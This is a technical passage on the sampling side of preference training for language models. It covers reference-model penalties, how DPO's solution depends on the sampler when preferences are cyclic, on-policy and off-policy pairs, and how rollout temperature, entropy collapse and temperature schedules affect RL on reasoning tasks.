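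This can cause harm only if the imitation leaves some weight on the bad behaviour, the reward favours it, and training reaches it. A neural network is not literally a weighted list of hypotheses, so the inequality describes an idealised imitation, not a measured property of SFT models. It still shows that a small KL divergence is reassuring only to the extent that the reference itself gives harmful text low probability.

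Adding a second reference increases the penalty for harmful responses if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the second reference gives those responses a probability of one in a million, and the policy would be 13.8 nats away from it, then the penalty with equal weights is based on the average of the two distances, about 10.4 nats. Resetting the reference to the latest copy of the policy removes part of the protection, because each round penalizes only the distance from that copy. A policy that moves 3 nats towards the harmful responses in one round starts the next with a penalty of zero and a reference that already produces them more often.

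## How the responses being compared are sampled

The pairs that DPO trains on are on-policy if the current policy generated both responses. Otherwise they are off-policy, and the responses may come from other models or from people. The source of the responses and the sampling temperature determine how often each possible response appears in the comparisons, which can change the trained policy even if people's preferences stay the same.

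### When the sampler changes the result

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that DPO has the same solution for every sampler only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They assume unlimited comparisons, a policy that can represent any distribution, and a sampler that gives every response nonzero probability.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, one set of scores correctly predicts the preference on every pair. Those scores minimise the loss on each pair separately, so the solution doesn't depend on how often each pair is sampled. If the model fails, no scores fit every pair, and training reduces the errors on common pairs by allowing larger errors on rare ones. The solution is the same for every sampler only if the Bradley-Terry model holds. If a sampler draws one pair almost all the time, the solution must match the true preference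 on that pair. A solution that is the same for every sampler must therefore match every pair, so the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

A cycle is the simplest violation. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the reference model gives each response the same probability and β = 0.1, DPO's solution is:

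| Sampler | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A twice as often as B or C | 15% | 3% | 82% |
| B twice as often as A or C | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| C twice as often as A or B | 3% | 82% | 15% |

The preferences are identical in all four rows. When A is common, C does well because it usually faces A, which it beats. The condition for the optimum makes this precise. If $\mu_j$ is the probability that the sampler draws response $j$, and $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, then for every response $k$

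$$\sum_j \mu_j\, P(k \succ j) = \sum_j \mu_j\, \sigma(\hat r_k - \hat r_j)$$

The left side is the actual win rate of $k$ against opponents from the sampler, and the right side is the win rate predicted from the implicit rewards. When A makes up half the samples, C wins 54% of the time, A 50% and B 46%, counting a comparison between identical responses as half a win. Implicit rewards of about 0.17 for C, 0 for A and −0.17 for B reproduce these rates. Dividing these rewards by β = 0.1 gives a policy in which C is more than five times as likely as A. At β = 0.5, C would get only 45% of the probability.

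Because the right side increases with $\hat r_k$, DPO ranks responses by their average win rate against the sampler. This ranking can differ from the majority's. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. If all three appear equally often, B has an average win rate of 66% and A only 51%, so B gets the highest implicit reward even though most people prefer A to either alternative. B's high average comes from its wins over C, so A ranks first only if C makes up less than about 2% of the samples.

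Chen and colleagues study this problem mainly in identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses the average win rate as the reward. They prove that no fixed sampler guarantees that such a majority winner is ranked first. For any given set of preferences with a majority winner, some sampler does, and that sampler can favour the responses people prefer. But choosing it requires already knowing something about the preferences that the data is supposed to reveal.

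### Responses missing from the data

Any real dataset leaves out nearly all possible responses. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that DPO's loss then does not determine the probabilities of the missing responses. Suppose the data compares only A and B, and the loss is lowest when A is three times as likely as B. A policy that gives A 75% and B 25% has the same loss as one that gives A 7.5%, B 2.5% and the other 90% to C, which nobody has judged. Penalised reinforcement learning would detect the move to C because it scores the policy's own responses. On-policy pairs give DPO a similar check, since C starts to appear in the comparisons once the policy generates it often.

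In a real network, the probabilities of missing responses also change, because all responses share the same weights. Kim and colleagues found that one gradient step on a single pair also made a response similar in meaning to the preferred one more likely. One step on a whole batch made many of the preferred responses less likely, a known effect called likelihood displacement. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to such similarities between responses.

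### Feeding the policy's samples back into training

Many projects repeat preference training, with the latest policy writing the next round's pairs and sometimes also serving as the next reference. Chen and colleagues model a round with two mixtures:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\, \pi_t + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_0$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current policy, α sets how closely the reference follows it, and λ is the share of samples it writes. The remaining samples come from a fixed source $\pi_0$. (Their β is the inverse of the penalty's weight; the conditions below keep β as the weight.)

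With cyclic preferences, the policy can keep shifting toward whichever response beats most of its latest samples. This happens in the three-group example when the fixed reference gives the responses equal probability, sampling is fully on-policy and β = 0.1. A policy that starts at 50% A, 25% B and 25% C moves to 82% C after one round, 98% B after two and more than 99% A after three.

If each majority in the cycle has size $\tfrac12 + a$, and both the original reference and the fixed source treat the responses equally, DPO fails to settle at the equal split when

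$$\alpha^2 + \frac{16\,a^2\lambda^2}{3\,\beta^2} \ge 1$$

In the example, $a$ is 1/6. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, the policy oscillates once it generates about 26% of the samples. At α = 0.9, 11% is enough, and at α = 1, any on-policy share causes oscillation. The condition for IPO has 1/3 in place of 16/3, so β can be four times smaller with IPO before the policy oscillates.

IPO also has a guarantee for any preferences. It converges to a single policy from any starting point if

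$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\lVert P - \tfrac12 \big\rVert < 1$$

where the norm is the largest singular value of the matrix of preference probabilities, after subtracting one half from each. For the three groups, it is 0.29. With a fixed reference and β = 0.1, convergence is certain as long as the policy writes less than 69% of the samples. The corresponding condition for DPO divides by the square of the smallest probability that the fixed source contributes to any response. For long texts that number is so tiny that no practical β would satisfy the condition.

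Consistent preferences cause a different problem. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each round of DPO multiplies its reference by $e^{r/\beta}$, whatever the sampler. If α is below 1, repeated rounds approach

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/(\beta(1-\alpha))}$$

so at α = 0.9 the policy ends up where a β ten times smaller would have taken it in one round. At α = 1 the exponent grows without limit, and the policy collapses onto the response with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO when preferences follow a consistent order and get stronger between responses further apart in it. Entropy falls to zero at α = 1, and below 1 the policy concentrates more as λ/(β(1−α)) grows.

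Their experiments apply these formulas to HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. For each pair of the four responses to a prompt, they picked one quality at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. This produced 118 cyclic sets of preferences and 4,924 consistently ordered ones. Over 3,000 rounds of IPO, larger values of α or λ/β led to stronger oscillation in the cyclic sets on average, and to entropy near zero in the ordered ones. The random choice of qualities helps create the cycles, so 118 isn't an estimate of how often people's preferences are cyclic. The experiments also don't train a language model, and studies that do usually stop after two or three rounds.

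### On-policy against off-policy pairs

Even when the sampler can't affect the optimum, it can affect how quickly training reaches it. DPO's gradient depends on the gap between the true and predicted preference probabilities, and the sigmoid flattens that gap when two responses have very different rewards. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse samplers that compensate by drawing such pairs more often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the error in the implicit reward differences after $T$ steps by $0.588^T$ for uniform sampling and by $0.611^{2^T-1}$ for a practical version of their sampler. After five steps, the bound is 0.07 for uniform sampling and less than one in a million for their sampler.

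For language models, they approximate this sampler by mixing logits. Some pairs consist of two ordinary responses from the current policy. In others, one response comes from a distribution that exaggerates how the policy differs from the reference, and the other from a distribution halfway between the two models. They compared this approximation with simpler samplers over three rounds of DPO. Each dataset had 10,000 training prompts, and they used a 7-billion-parameter model for Safe-RLHF and a 3-billion-parameter model for Iterative-Prompt. The table shows how often the final policy beat the reference model on test prompts, with standard deviations over three random seeds.

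| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 73.3% ± 0.5 | 79.0% ± 0.9 |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% ± 0.2 | 83.5% ± 0.9 |
| One from each | 78.7% ± 0.2 | 82.1% ± 1.3 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% ± 0.8 | 84.4% ± 1.7 |

On-policy pairs beat pairs from the reference model by 4.5 to 5 points, much more than the variation between seeds. The mixed sampler's further gain is clear only on Safe-RLHF. On one of the two datasets, the mixed sampler used no ordinary on-policy pairs, although the other kind of pair gave no stable advantage alone in simulations. The same reward model was used to label the pairs and decide the wins, so over-optimisation would not show up in the results. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that reward model scores are not enough and say they lacked the resources for standard benchmarks.

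Another way to improve the pairs is to keep only the best of several samples. In a simplified model with normally distributed responses, Kim and colleagues find that using the best of $K$ samples as one response in each pair strengthens the training signal most when the policy is far from its target. Close to the target, it can reduce the curvature of the loss, one of their two measures of that signal. They also tested the idea on an 8-billion-parameter SFT model from the Tulu 3 project. They replaced the preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the SFT model's best samples, as scored by a reward model, and the resulting policy beat ordinary DPO 52.7% of the time. A second round with samples from that policy beat the first 52.1% of the time and ordinary DPO 58.6% of the time. Distinguishing 52.7% from an even split takes about 1,300 independent comparisons, and the 58.6% figure compares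 two rounds of training with one.

None of this shows that on-policy pairs are always better. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two rounds of DPO with every combination of on-policy and off-policy pairs. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, and PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs. Scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

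| Pairs used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Off-policy | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| On-policy | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

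On-policy pairs were better for Llama-3 in both rounds. Zephyr did best with off-policy pairs first and on-policy pairs second, scoring 14 points higher than it did with two on-policy rounds. Phi-2 barely improved with any combination, and most of its differences are too small to interpret.

To test whether the source of the response pairs or their content matters, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3. These responses are off-policy for Zephyr, but they are better and less varied than UltraFeedback's. In the first round of training, they raised Zephyr's score only to 13.53, about as far as its own samples did. After a first round on UltraFeedback, they raised it to 29.32, compared with 23.77 for more UltraFeedback pairs and 33.28 for on-policy pairs. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied responses early in preference training and good responses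 once it is more advanced.

They also propose using the preference model before each round to compare the policy's responses with the off-policy ones, then training on whichever set wins more often. This method picked the better option in eight of the nine cases in the table and in all six further cases with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. Off-policy pairs did better in all six, though by less than a point each time for Pythia.

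In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a lightly tuned Mistral model did better when trained on pairs of responses from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than on pairs of its own responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been through more post-training, did better with their own. A plausible reason is that a weak policy rarely samples a response good enough to learn from, while a strong one gains more from comparisons between responses it would write itself.

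### The temperature used to write pairs

Temperature changes how often each response appears, so it can also affect DPO's solution. In the cycle of preferences, suppose each response is a single token and, at temperature 1, the model generating the pairs gives A a probability of 50% and B and C 25% each. The reference model still gives all three equal probabilities, and β is 0.1.

| Temperature | Share of A in the samples | Trained policy's probability of C |
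|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 97% |
| 1 | 50% | 82% |
| 2 | 41% | 61% |

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, sampling temperature would not change the result given unlimited data, but with limited data it affects how much can be learned from each pair of responses.

At a low temperature, many pairs are nearly identical. If the only possible responses are three single tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, two independent samples match 51% of the time at temperature 1, 63% at 0.7 and 93% at 0.3. A pair of identical responses contributes nothing to DPO's gradient, because the two log-ratios cancel. Long responses rarely match exactly, but the log-ratios of a shared opening cancel in the same way. Similar responses also tend to have similar rewards, which makes their labels unreliable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 gives the better response only a 52.5% chance of being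 preferred. Drawing more responses and keeping the best and worst widens the gap, but by less when the responses are similar.

A high temperature produces more varied pairs, but also text that the policy would seldom generate at its usual temperature. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, each sampled from the same three logits. If the response is sampled at temperature 1.5, its log-probability under the policy at temperature 1 is on average 32 nats lower than that of a response sampled at temperature 1. DPO normally starts by giving such a pair the same weight as any other, so much of the training can go into rejecting text that was already unlikely, with little effect on what the policy usually generates.

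Published settings mostly fall between these extremes. Shi and colleagues generated all their training pairs at a temperature of 0.7, so their comparison of samplers applies only to that temperature. Wang and colleagues used 0.8 for on-policy pairs and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses to each prompt. In their own method, a stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens and the policy finishes the response at 0.6. A better opening tends to lead to a better response, and the lower temperature keeps the continuation close to what the policy would normally write. They report that training on these pairs works better than training on purely on-policy or purely off-policy pairs. However, the comparison changed the opening and the temperature together, and it used policies of at most nine billion parameters with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so it doesn't justify recommending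 0.6 more generally.

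## How sampling temperature affects what reinforcement learning finds

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses it samples. The sampling temperature affects which responses those are, so it can determine whether training finds a good one. Almost all the controlled experiments use mathematics and code, where a program checks the answers, so they aren't evidence about human preferences.

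### Three settings that act like temperatures

The rollout temperature divides the logits when the policy generates training responses. The deployment temperature does the same when the finished model answers users. The penalty weight β also acts like a temperature, because the formula for the optimal policy divides the reward by β just as the softmax divides logits by $T$. Lowering β or the deployment temperature concentrates probability, but not in the same way. In the earlier example, A earned no reward and B and C earned 1 each. If each response is a single token, the results are:

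| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, deployed at T = 1 | 24.0% | 63.3% | 12.7% |
| β = 0.25, deployed at T = 1 | 4.1% | 79.9% | 16.0% |
| β = 0.5, deployed at T = 0.5 | 12.1% | 84.5% | 3.4% |

Halving β leaves B five times as likely as C. Halving the deployment temperature squares those odds, so B becomes 25 times as likely. The reason is that tempering raises the whole trained distribution to the power $1/T$, including the part that comes from the reference model:

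$$\pi^*(y \mid x)^{1/T} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1/T}\, e^{r(x,y)/(\beta T)}$$

A low deployment temperature therefore amplifies the reference model's arbitrary preferences along with the differences in reward.

This formula applies temperature to whole responses, but real samplers apply it to one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with "Yes" 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and with "No" 40% of the time, always followed by the same ending. At a temperature of 0.5, applying temperature to each token raises the share of "Yes" to 69%, because the number of possible endings doesn't affect the probability of the first token. Applying it to whole responses would instead lower the share of "Yes" to 18%, because each "Yes" response has a probability of just 6%, while the only "No" response has a probability of 40%.

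If the learner applies the rollout temperature too, training maximises the reward of the tempered policy. The network can then cancel out any constant $T$ by multiplying its logits by $T$. A constant temperature therefore doesn't change which distributions the policy can reach. It changes where training starts and which rollouts it produces along the way. (A learner that ignores the temperature introduces errors of its own, which the next section covers.)

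### The chance of sampling a rare solution

Suppose a policy chooses among three ways to solve a problem with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and only the last one works. If the first token settles the choice, temperature has a large effect on whether a group of eight rollouts includes the working method:

| Rollout temperature | Working method in one rollout | Working method in at least one of eight | At least one correct solution in eight, with 50 more steps |
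|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0% | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 34% | 22% |
| 1.2 | 7.2% | 45% | 18% |

If no response in a group uses the working method, all the group's advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing about that method. Similarly, on an easy problem, the policy learns nothing about its rare mistakes from a group in which every response is correct. If the policy is right 95% of the time at temperature 1, a group of eight responses contains a mistake 34% of the time at that temperature but only 6% of the time at 0.6.

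In the last column, the policy must also get 50 more tokens right after choosing the method, each with a probability of 99% at temperature 1. That probability rises to 99.95% at 0.6 and falls to 97.9% at 1.2, and the errors accumulate. Temperature 1 is the best of the three with 50 tokens, and 0.6 is the best with 200, though even then only 7% of groups contain a correct solution. The best temperature therefore depends on how long the responses are and how concentrated the policy's token probabilities already are.

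### Comparisons of constant temperatures

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, compared rollout temperatures of 0.6 and 1 on an early version of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both runs used only mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, and both models answered the test questions at temperature 0.6. Training at temperature 1 gave lower test accuracy in the early steps but a larger final improvement. At 0.6, entropy was either very low from the start or fell almost to zero within about 100 steps, and learning slowed and eventually stalled. He, Liu and colleagues suspect that when the rollouts in a group are too similar, the updates concentrate probability on a small set of tokens.

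The results are curves from one pair of runs, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Both runs also had an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell to 0.2 or below. The bonus probably narrowed the gap between the runs, since it counteracted the problem that the low temperature causes.

A higher sampling temperature isn't always better, as Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found when they compared three temperatures in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They started from a seven-billion-parameter SFT model and trained it on mathematics with GRPO, again without a KL penalty. They measured accuracy on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The table gives the scores as percentages, all from answers sampled at temperature 0.6.

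| Rollout temperature | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | Entropy during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.0 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 | – |
| 0.6 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 | Starts at 0.15, stays below 0.2 |
| 0.85 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 | Rises from 0.26 to 0.38 |
| 1 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 | Falls from 0.4 to 0.22 |

The middle temperature, 0.85, did best on all four tests, although it beat temperature 1 by only 0.1 points on AIME 2025. With 64 attempts per problem, random sampling gives AIME 2024 scores a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the three-point gap between temperatures 0.6 and 0.85 is unlikely to be sampling noise. Differences between training runs would add further uncertainty.

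Entropy fell at temperature 1 and rose at 0.85. Liu and colleagues point out that the average reward early in training was 3–4% lower at temperature 1. They suggest that the lower reward pushed the policy back towards safe choices, while the higher reward at 0.85 led it to keep exploring.

Their rule of thumb, derived from several trials, is to choose the temperature that keeps the entropy of the tempered distribution around 0.3. This is an average over tokens, most of which are nearly certain. For example, if four in five tokens have almost no entropy and the rest average 1.5, the overall figure is about 0.3. The rule has the advantage of adapting to the model, because a model with sharper probabilities needs a higher temperature to reach the same entropy. But the three runs in the table support it only loosely. Entropy in the best run moved away from 0.3 as the run went on, and entropy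 in the run at temperature 1 passed through 0.3 as it fell.

Small base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning, seem to do well at higher temperatures. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters at temperatures of 0.6, 1 and 1.2, and both models had the best average accuracy at 1.2. In *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested many constant temperatures on a 1.5-billion-parameter base model and found that training converged well only below 1.4. That model could write at most 2,048 tokens, while the AceReason runs allowed about 16,000. Length may therefore explain part of the difference in results, as in the worked example, but the models and training data also differed.

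In code training, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 can improve accuracy on programming problems, but it risks entropy explosion, an instability in which entropy keeps growing instead of settling.

### Why entropy collapses

Entropy collapse is an early fall in the policy's entropy to near zero, after which the rollouts are too similar for the policy to learn much from them. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui et al., 2025) explains this fall through the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage.

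The relation follows from a short calculation. Suppose an update adds $\eta A(a)$ to the logit of each possible token $a$, where $A(a)$ is the token's advantage and $\eta$ is a small step size. Each probability then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{d\eta} = \pi(a)\big(A(a) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[A]\big)$$

Substituting this into the derivative of the entropy $H$ gives

$$\frac{dH}{d\eta} = -\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\ln \pi(a),\, A(a)\big)$$

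Entropy falls when likely tokens have above-average advantages and rises when unlikely ones do. For the earlier policy with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the covariance is 0.27 if the most likely option is correct, so entropy falls. If only the least likely option is correct, the covariance is −0.11, so entropy rises at first, then falls once that option has become the most likely one. With an ordinary gradient step, each logit changes in proportion to the token's probability times its advantage, so likely tokens have even more influence.

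After supervised fine-tuning, a model's most likely tokens are usually correct, so the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage is mostly positive. Each update therefore lowers the policy's entropy and makes rare alternatives rarer in the next batch. Entropy explosion requires a negative covariance, with unlikely tokens receiving above-average advantages for long enough to flatten the distribution.

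A policy normally loses some entropy as it learns, since one that always gives the one correct answer has no entropy left. The loss becomes a problem when it happens before the policy has found better solutions. He and colleagues report that faster entropy collapse generally went with lower test accuracy, and that slowing it could improve the results. They also found that using more prompts per batch or more rollouts per prompt had only a minor effect on entropy, while a higher temperature had a large effect on its initial value. But even at temperature 1, entropy eventually fell, as expected if the network can offset a constant temperature by enlarging its logits.

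Other methods act on entropy directly. He and colleagues used an entropy bonus whose weight rises by 0.005 after each step with entropy below 0.2 and falls by the same amount after each step with entropy above 0.2. They adjusted the weight during training because the right fixed value varied with the training data and was hard to predict. Cui and colleagues instead limit the updates on tokens with the highest covariance, which lets most of the policy keep learning freely.

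### Changing the temperature during training

A constant temperature applies the same randomness to a choice of method and to a line of arithmetic. In the worked example, using 1.2 for the choice of method and 0.6 for the 50 tokens after it would give a group of eight a 44% chance of containing a correct solution, twice the best result with a constant temperature. Temperature schedules are appealing for this reason, although the example makes scheduling easy because its only important choice comes at the start.

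Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*, propose such a schedule, exploratory annealed decoding (EAD). It sets the temperature of token $t$ to

$$T_t = \max\{1 + T_{\max} - e^{t/d},\ T_{\min}\}$$

with $T_{\max}$ = 1.2 and, for their smaller models, $T_{\min}$ = 0.1. The constant $d$ controls how fast the temperature falls. It starts at 25 and grows by 5 with every training step, because responses get longer as training goes on. The first few tokens stay at temperature 1, since they are often stock phrases or a repetition of the question.

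The schedule changes greatly during training. At $d$ = 25, the temperature drops below 1 after about 5 tokens and reaches its minimum of 0.1 after about 19, so nearly all of a long response is sampled almost deterministically. After 1,000 steps, $d$ is 5,025, and the temperature drops below 1 after about 900 tokens and reaches 0.1 after about 3,700. Any benefit could therefore come from the falling temperature within each response, the rising average temperature over training, or both.

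To support the idea of exploring early, Yang and colleagues branched responses from a distilled Llama model at different points. Majority votes were more accurate when the responses branched early than when they branched late. They also argue from information theory that entropy should fall from token to token, but this isn't true of every text. If responses always open with the same word and then split into several methods, entropy is higher at the second token than at the first.

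They trained models of 1, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, and compared EAD with constant temperatures of 0.6, 1 and 1.2. Models trained with EAD solved more problems within 16 attempts, and EAD also worked with GRPO and with the algorithm of Cui and colleagues. Its lead was smaller with 16 rollouts per prompt than with fewer, which makes sense if its main benefit is finding varied solutions with few rollouts. The 7-billion-parameter model needed a minimum temperature of 0.8, because lower values could produce plausible but wrong solutions. EAD's schedule has many settings, so it has more room for tuning than a constant temperature with three candidate values.

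Zhuang and colleagues' token-level method compares the model's entropy at each step with that of recent tokens, then uses a high temperature for the most uncertain steps and a low one for the rest. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 26.7% on four mathematics tests, compared with 24.6% after training at a constant temperature of 1.2 and 23.1% at 1. Most of the gain over 1.2 came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

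The same method lowered the share of AIME 2025 problems solved within 256 attempts from 53.3% to 40.5%. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to stronger exploration spreading probability over more solution paths. But a policy that covered more paths should solve more problems in 256 attempts, so the drop looks more like a loss of variety. In another experiment with a reasoning model, the method did well for about 100 steps before the model's accuracy fell sharply, even though its training reward still matched that of the constant-temperature run.

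They also sampled at several temperatures for the same prompt, which removes the need to find the best one in advance. A mixture of five values from 1.0 to 1.4 kept up with the fastest constant temperature and passed it at step 95. When they replaced four of the five values with temperatures from 1.8 to 2.1, the mixture still matched training at a constant temperature of 1. With values from 2.8 to 3.1 instead, the score fell only from 0.56 to 0.51.

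That tolerance is not very surprising. At a temperature near 3, most rollouts are probably nonsense and score zero, so the rollouts at temperature 1 provide nearly all the correct answers. The other rollouts waste computation, but much of what they teach the policy is to avoid text it rarely produces anyway. However, mixing temperatures changes the meaning of the GRPO baseline, because a response's advantage then partly reflects the temperature at which the policy wrote it.

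Raising the temperature during training is another way to offset falling entropy. An increase of 0.1 every 50 steps did about as well as a steady rise to the same level, while 0.05 every 25 steps did worse. Zhuang and colleagues think the more frequent increases added uncertainty before the policy had made use of the previous increase. They ran all these tests on models with 1.5 billion parameters and acknowledge that the results may not hold for larger ones.

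### Learned temperatures

Two methods from 2026 learn the temperature from the reward. TAMPO, introduced in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), chooses one temperature for each training step from a list of candidates. It then calculates how probable each finished rollout would have been under every candidate, which takes no extra rollouts. If a rollout scored well, the candidates that make it most probable become more likely to be chosen at later steps, and if it scored badly, they become less likely.

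For a given sequence of tokens, the log-likelihood has a single peak, at the temperature where the average logit of the sampled tokens equals the expected average at that temperature. With the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, the expected value is 1.58 at temperature 1 and 1.41 at temperature 1.5, so a temperature of 1.5 best fits a rollout whose sampled tokens have an average logit of 1.41.

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the method favors a temperature only if it fits the good rollouts better than the bad ones. If all eight rollouts miss the rare solution, their advantages are all zero, and the method can't learn from that group that a higher temperature would have found it.

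In IntroLLM, a method by Zhou and colleagues, a small network reads the language model's internal state at every token, decides whether to change the sampling temperature, and if so draws a new value. GRPO trains this network and the language model in turn, using the same advantages. The network learned to choose high temperatures for uncertain reasoning steps and low ones for calculations and final answers.

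Dang and colleagues report that TAMPO beat constant and hand-designed temperatures on five mathematics tests. Zhou and colleagues ran their own comparison, which includes EAD and TAMPO. The table shows average accuracy over eight attempts on six mathematics tests, and the average share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts on the three tests where they measured it. All figures are percentages.

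| Rollout temperature | 1.7B, average accuracy | 1.7B, solved in 8 attempts | 4B, average accuracy | 4B, solved in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.6 | 27.72 | 57.70 | 37.63 | 67.97 |
| Constant 1 | 28.88 | 56.06 | 38.50 | 68.44 |
| Constant 1.2 | 29.36 | 59.58 | 39.60 | 68.17 |
| EAD | 29.41 | 59.71 | 39.66 | 68.79 |
| TAMPO | 28.28 | 59.38 | 38.83 | 69.21 |
| IntroLLM | 30.47 | 61.79 | 40.91 | 73.50 |

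In average accuracy, EAD only matched the best constant temperature, TAMPO fell below it, and IntroLLM beat it by 1.1 and 1.3 points. This comparison comes from a competing method's developers, so the results for both TAMPO and IntroLLM need independent confirmation.

IntroLLM's lead is also uncertain. Its largest gain in accuracy was on AIME 2024, where the 4-billion-parameter model scored 19.2% against 14.6% for a constant temperature of 1.2, a difference of about one and a half problems out of 30. Liu and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.8 points in scores on this test with 16 attempts per problem, which implies about 2.5 points with eight attempts if these models vary as much. The difference between two such scores would then have a standard error of about 3.6 points, so sampling noise alone could explain the 4.6-point gap.

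The best constant temperature, 1.2, was the highest one tested. A value of 1.3 might have done better, so the comparison can't show that learning the temperature beats tuning it carefully. The best argument for the adaptive methods may be that they avoid a search over constant temperatures, but most of them add new settings that need tuning.

### Temperature at deployment

The best temperature for training can differ from the best one for answering questions, because training needs rollouts varied enough to compare, while a user usually needs one good answer. Before reinforcement learning, the AceReason SFT model scored 48.4% on AIME 2025 at a temperature of 0.6, 46.3% at 0.85 and 45.4% at 1. On each of the other three tests, its scores at these temperatures were within a point of one another. Yet 0.85 was the best temperature for training.

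Lowering the temperature raises accuracy on problems where the model's most likely answer is right and lowers it on the others. If a model chooses between two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 69% and 31%. A low temperature also makes extra attempts less useful, because they tend to give the same answer. Zhuang and colleagues therefore tested their base models at 0.2 for average accuracy and at 0.6 for the share of problems solved in 256 attempts.

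A lower temperature at deployment also makes the distribution sharper than the one rewarded in training. If the model is sampled at a temperature of 0.85 in training and 0.6 in deployment, the change raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 0.85/0.6, or about 1.4. A token that had a probability of 80% against a single alternative during training then has a probability of 88%. The change is much smaller for a policy whose entropy has already collapsed, because a token that was almost certain can't become much more likely.

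Preference training changes how concentrated a model's probabilities are, so the best sampling temperature may change too. For this reason, Meta retuned the temperature between rounds of preference training for Llama 2 in 2023.

### Rollout temperature with a reward model

Few controlled experiments compare rollout temperatures using a reward model trained on human preferences. The published settings of the early projects don't isolate the effect of temperature.

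The results from mathematics may not hold with a reward model. A checker usually gives a score of 0 or 1, so a group often contains only failures or only successes, and a higher temperature helps by producing both. A reward model gives graded scores, which almost never tie, so nearly every group produces some gradient. But if four similar responses score 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03, GRPO gives them the same advantages as scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, because it divides by the standard deviation. At a low temperature, training may therefore amplify differences that are mostly noise in the reward model.

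A high temperature produces more of the unusual text that a reward model may misjudge, whereas a checker still judges the final answer correctly. Most of the mathematics runs described above also had no KL penalty, so they don't show how the penalty and the temperature interact. Developers who train a model in stages can set a different temperature for each stage, for example 0.6 when a reward model scores the rollouts and 1 for mathematics and code.

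## When responses are sampled from a different distribution than the one being trained

The policy gradient is derived for responses sampled from the policy being trained, but in practice the sampler and the learner often differ. The sampler may use a temperature that the learner's probability calculation leaves out, discard unlikely tokens through top-k or top-p, run at lower numerical precision, or use weights that are many updates old. The algebra holds for any reward, but the experiments on this problem use verifiable rewards, nearly always in mathematics, so they aren't evidence about training on human preferences.

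### Why a constant baseline stops being harmless

Each sampled token $a$ contributes $A\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$ to the gradient, where $A$ is the advantage. Suppose every advantage rises by the same constant $c$. If the policy itself draws the tokens, the average contribution of that constant is

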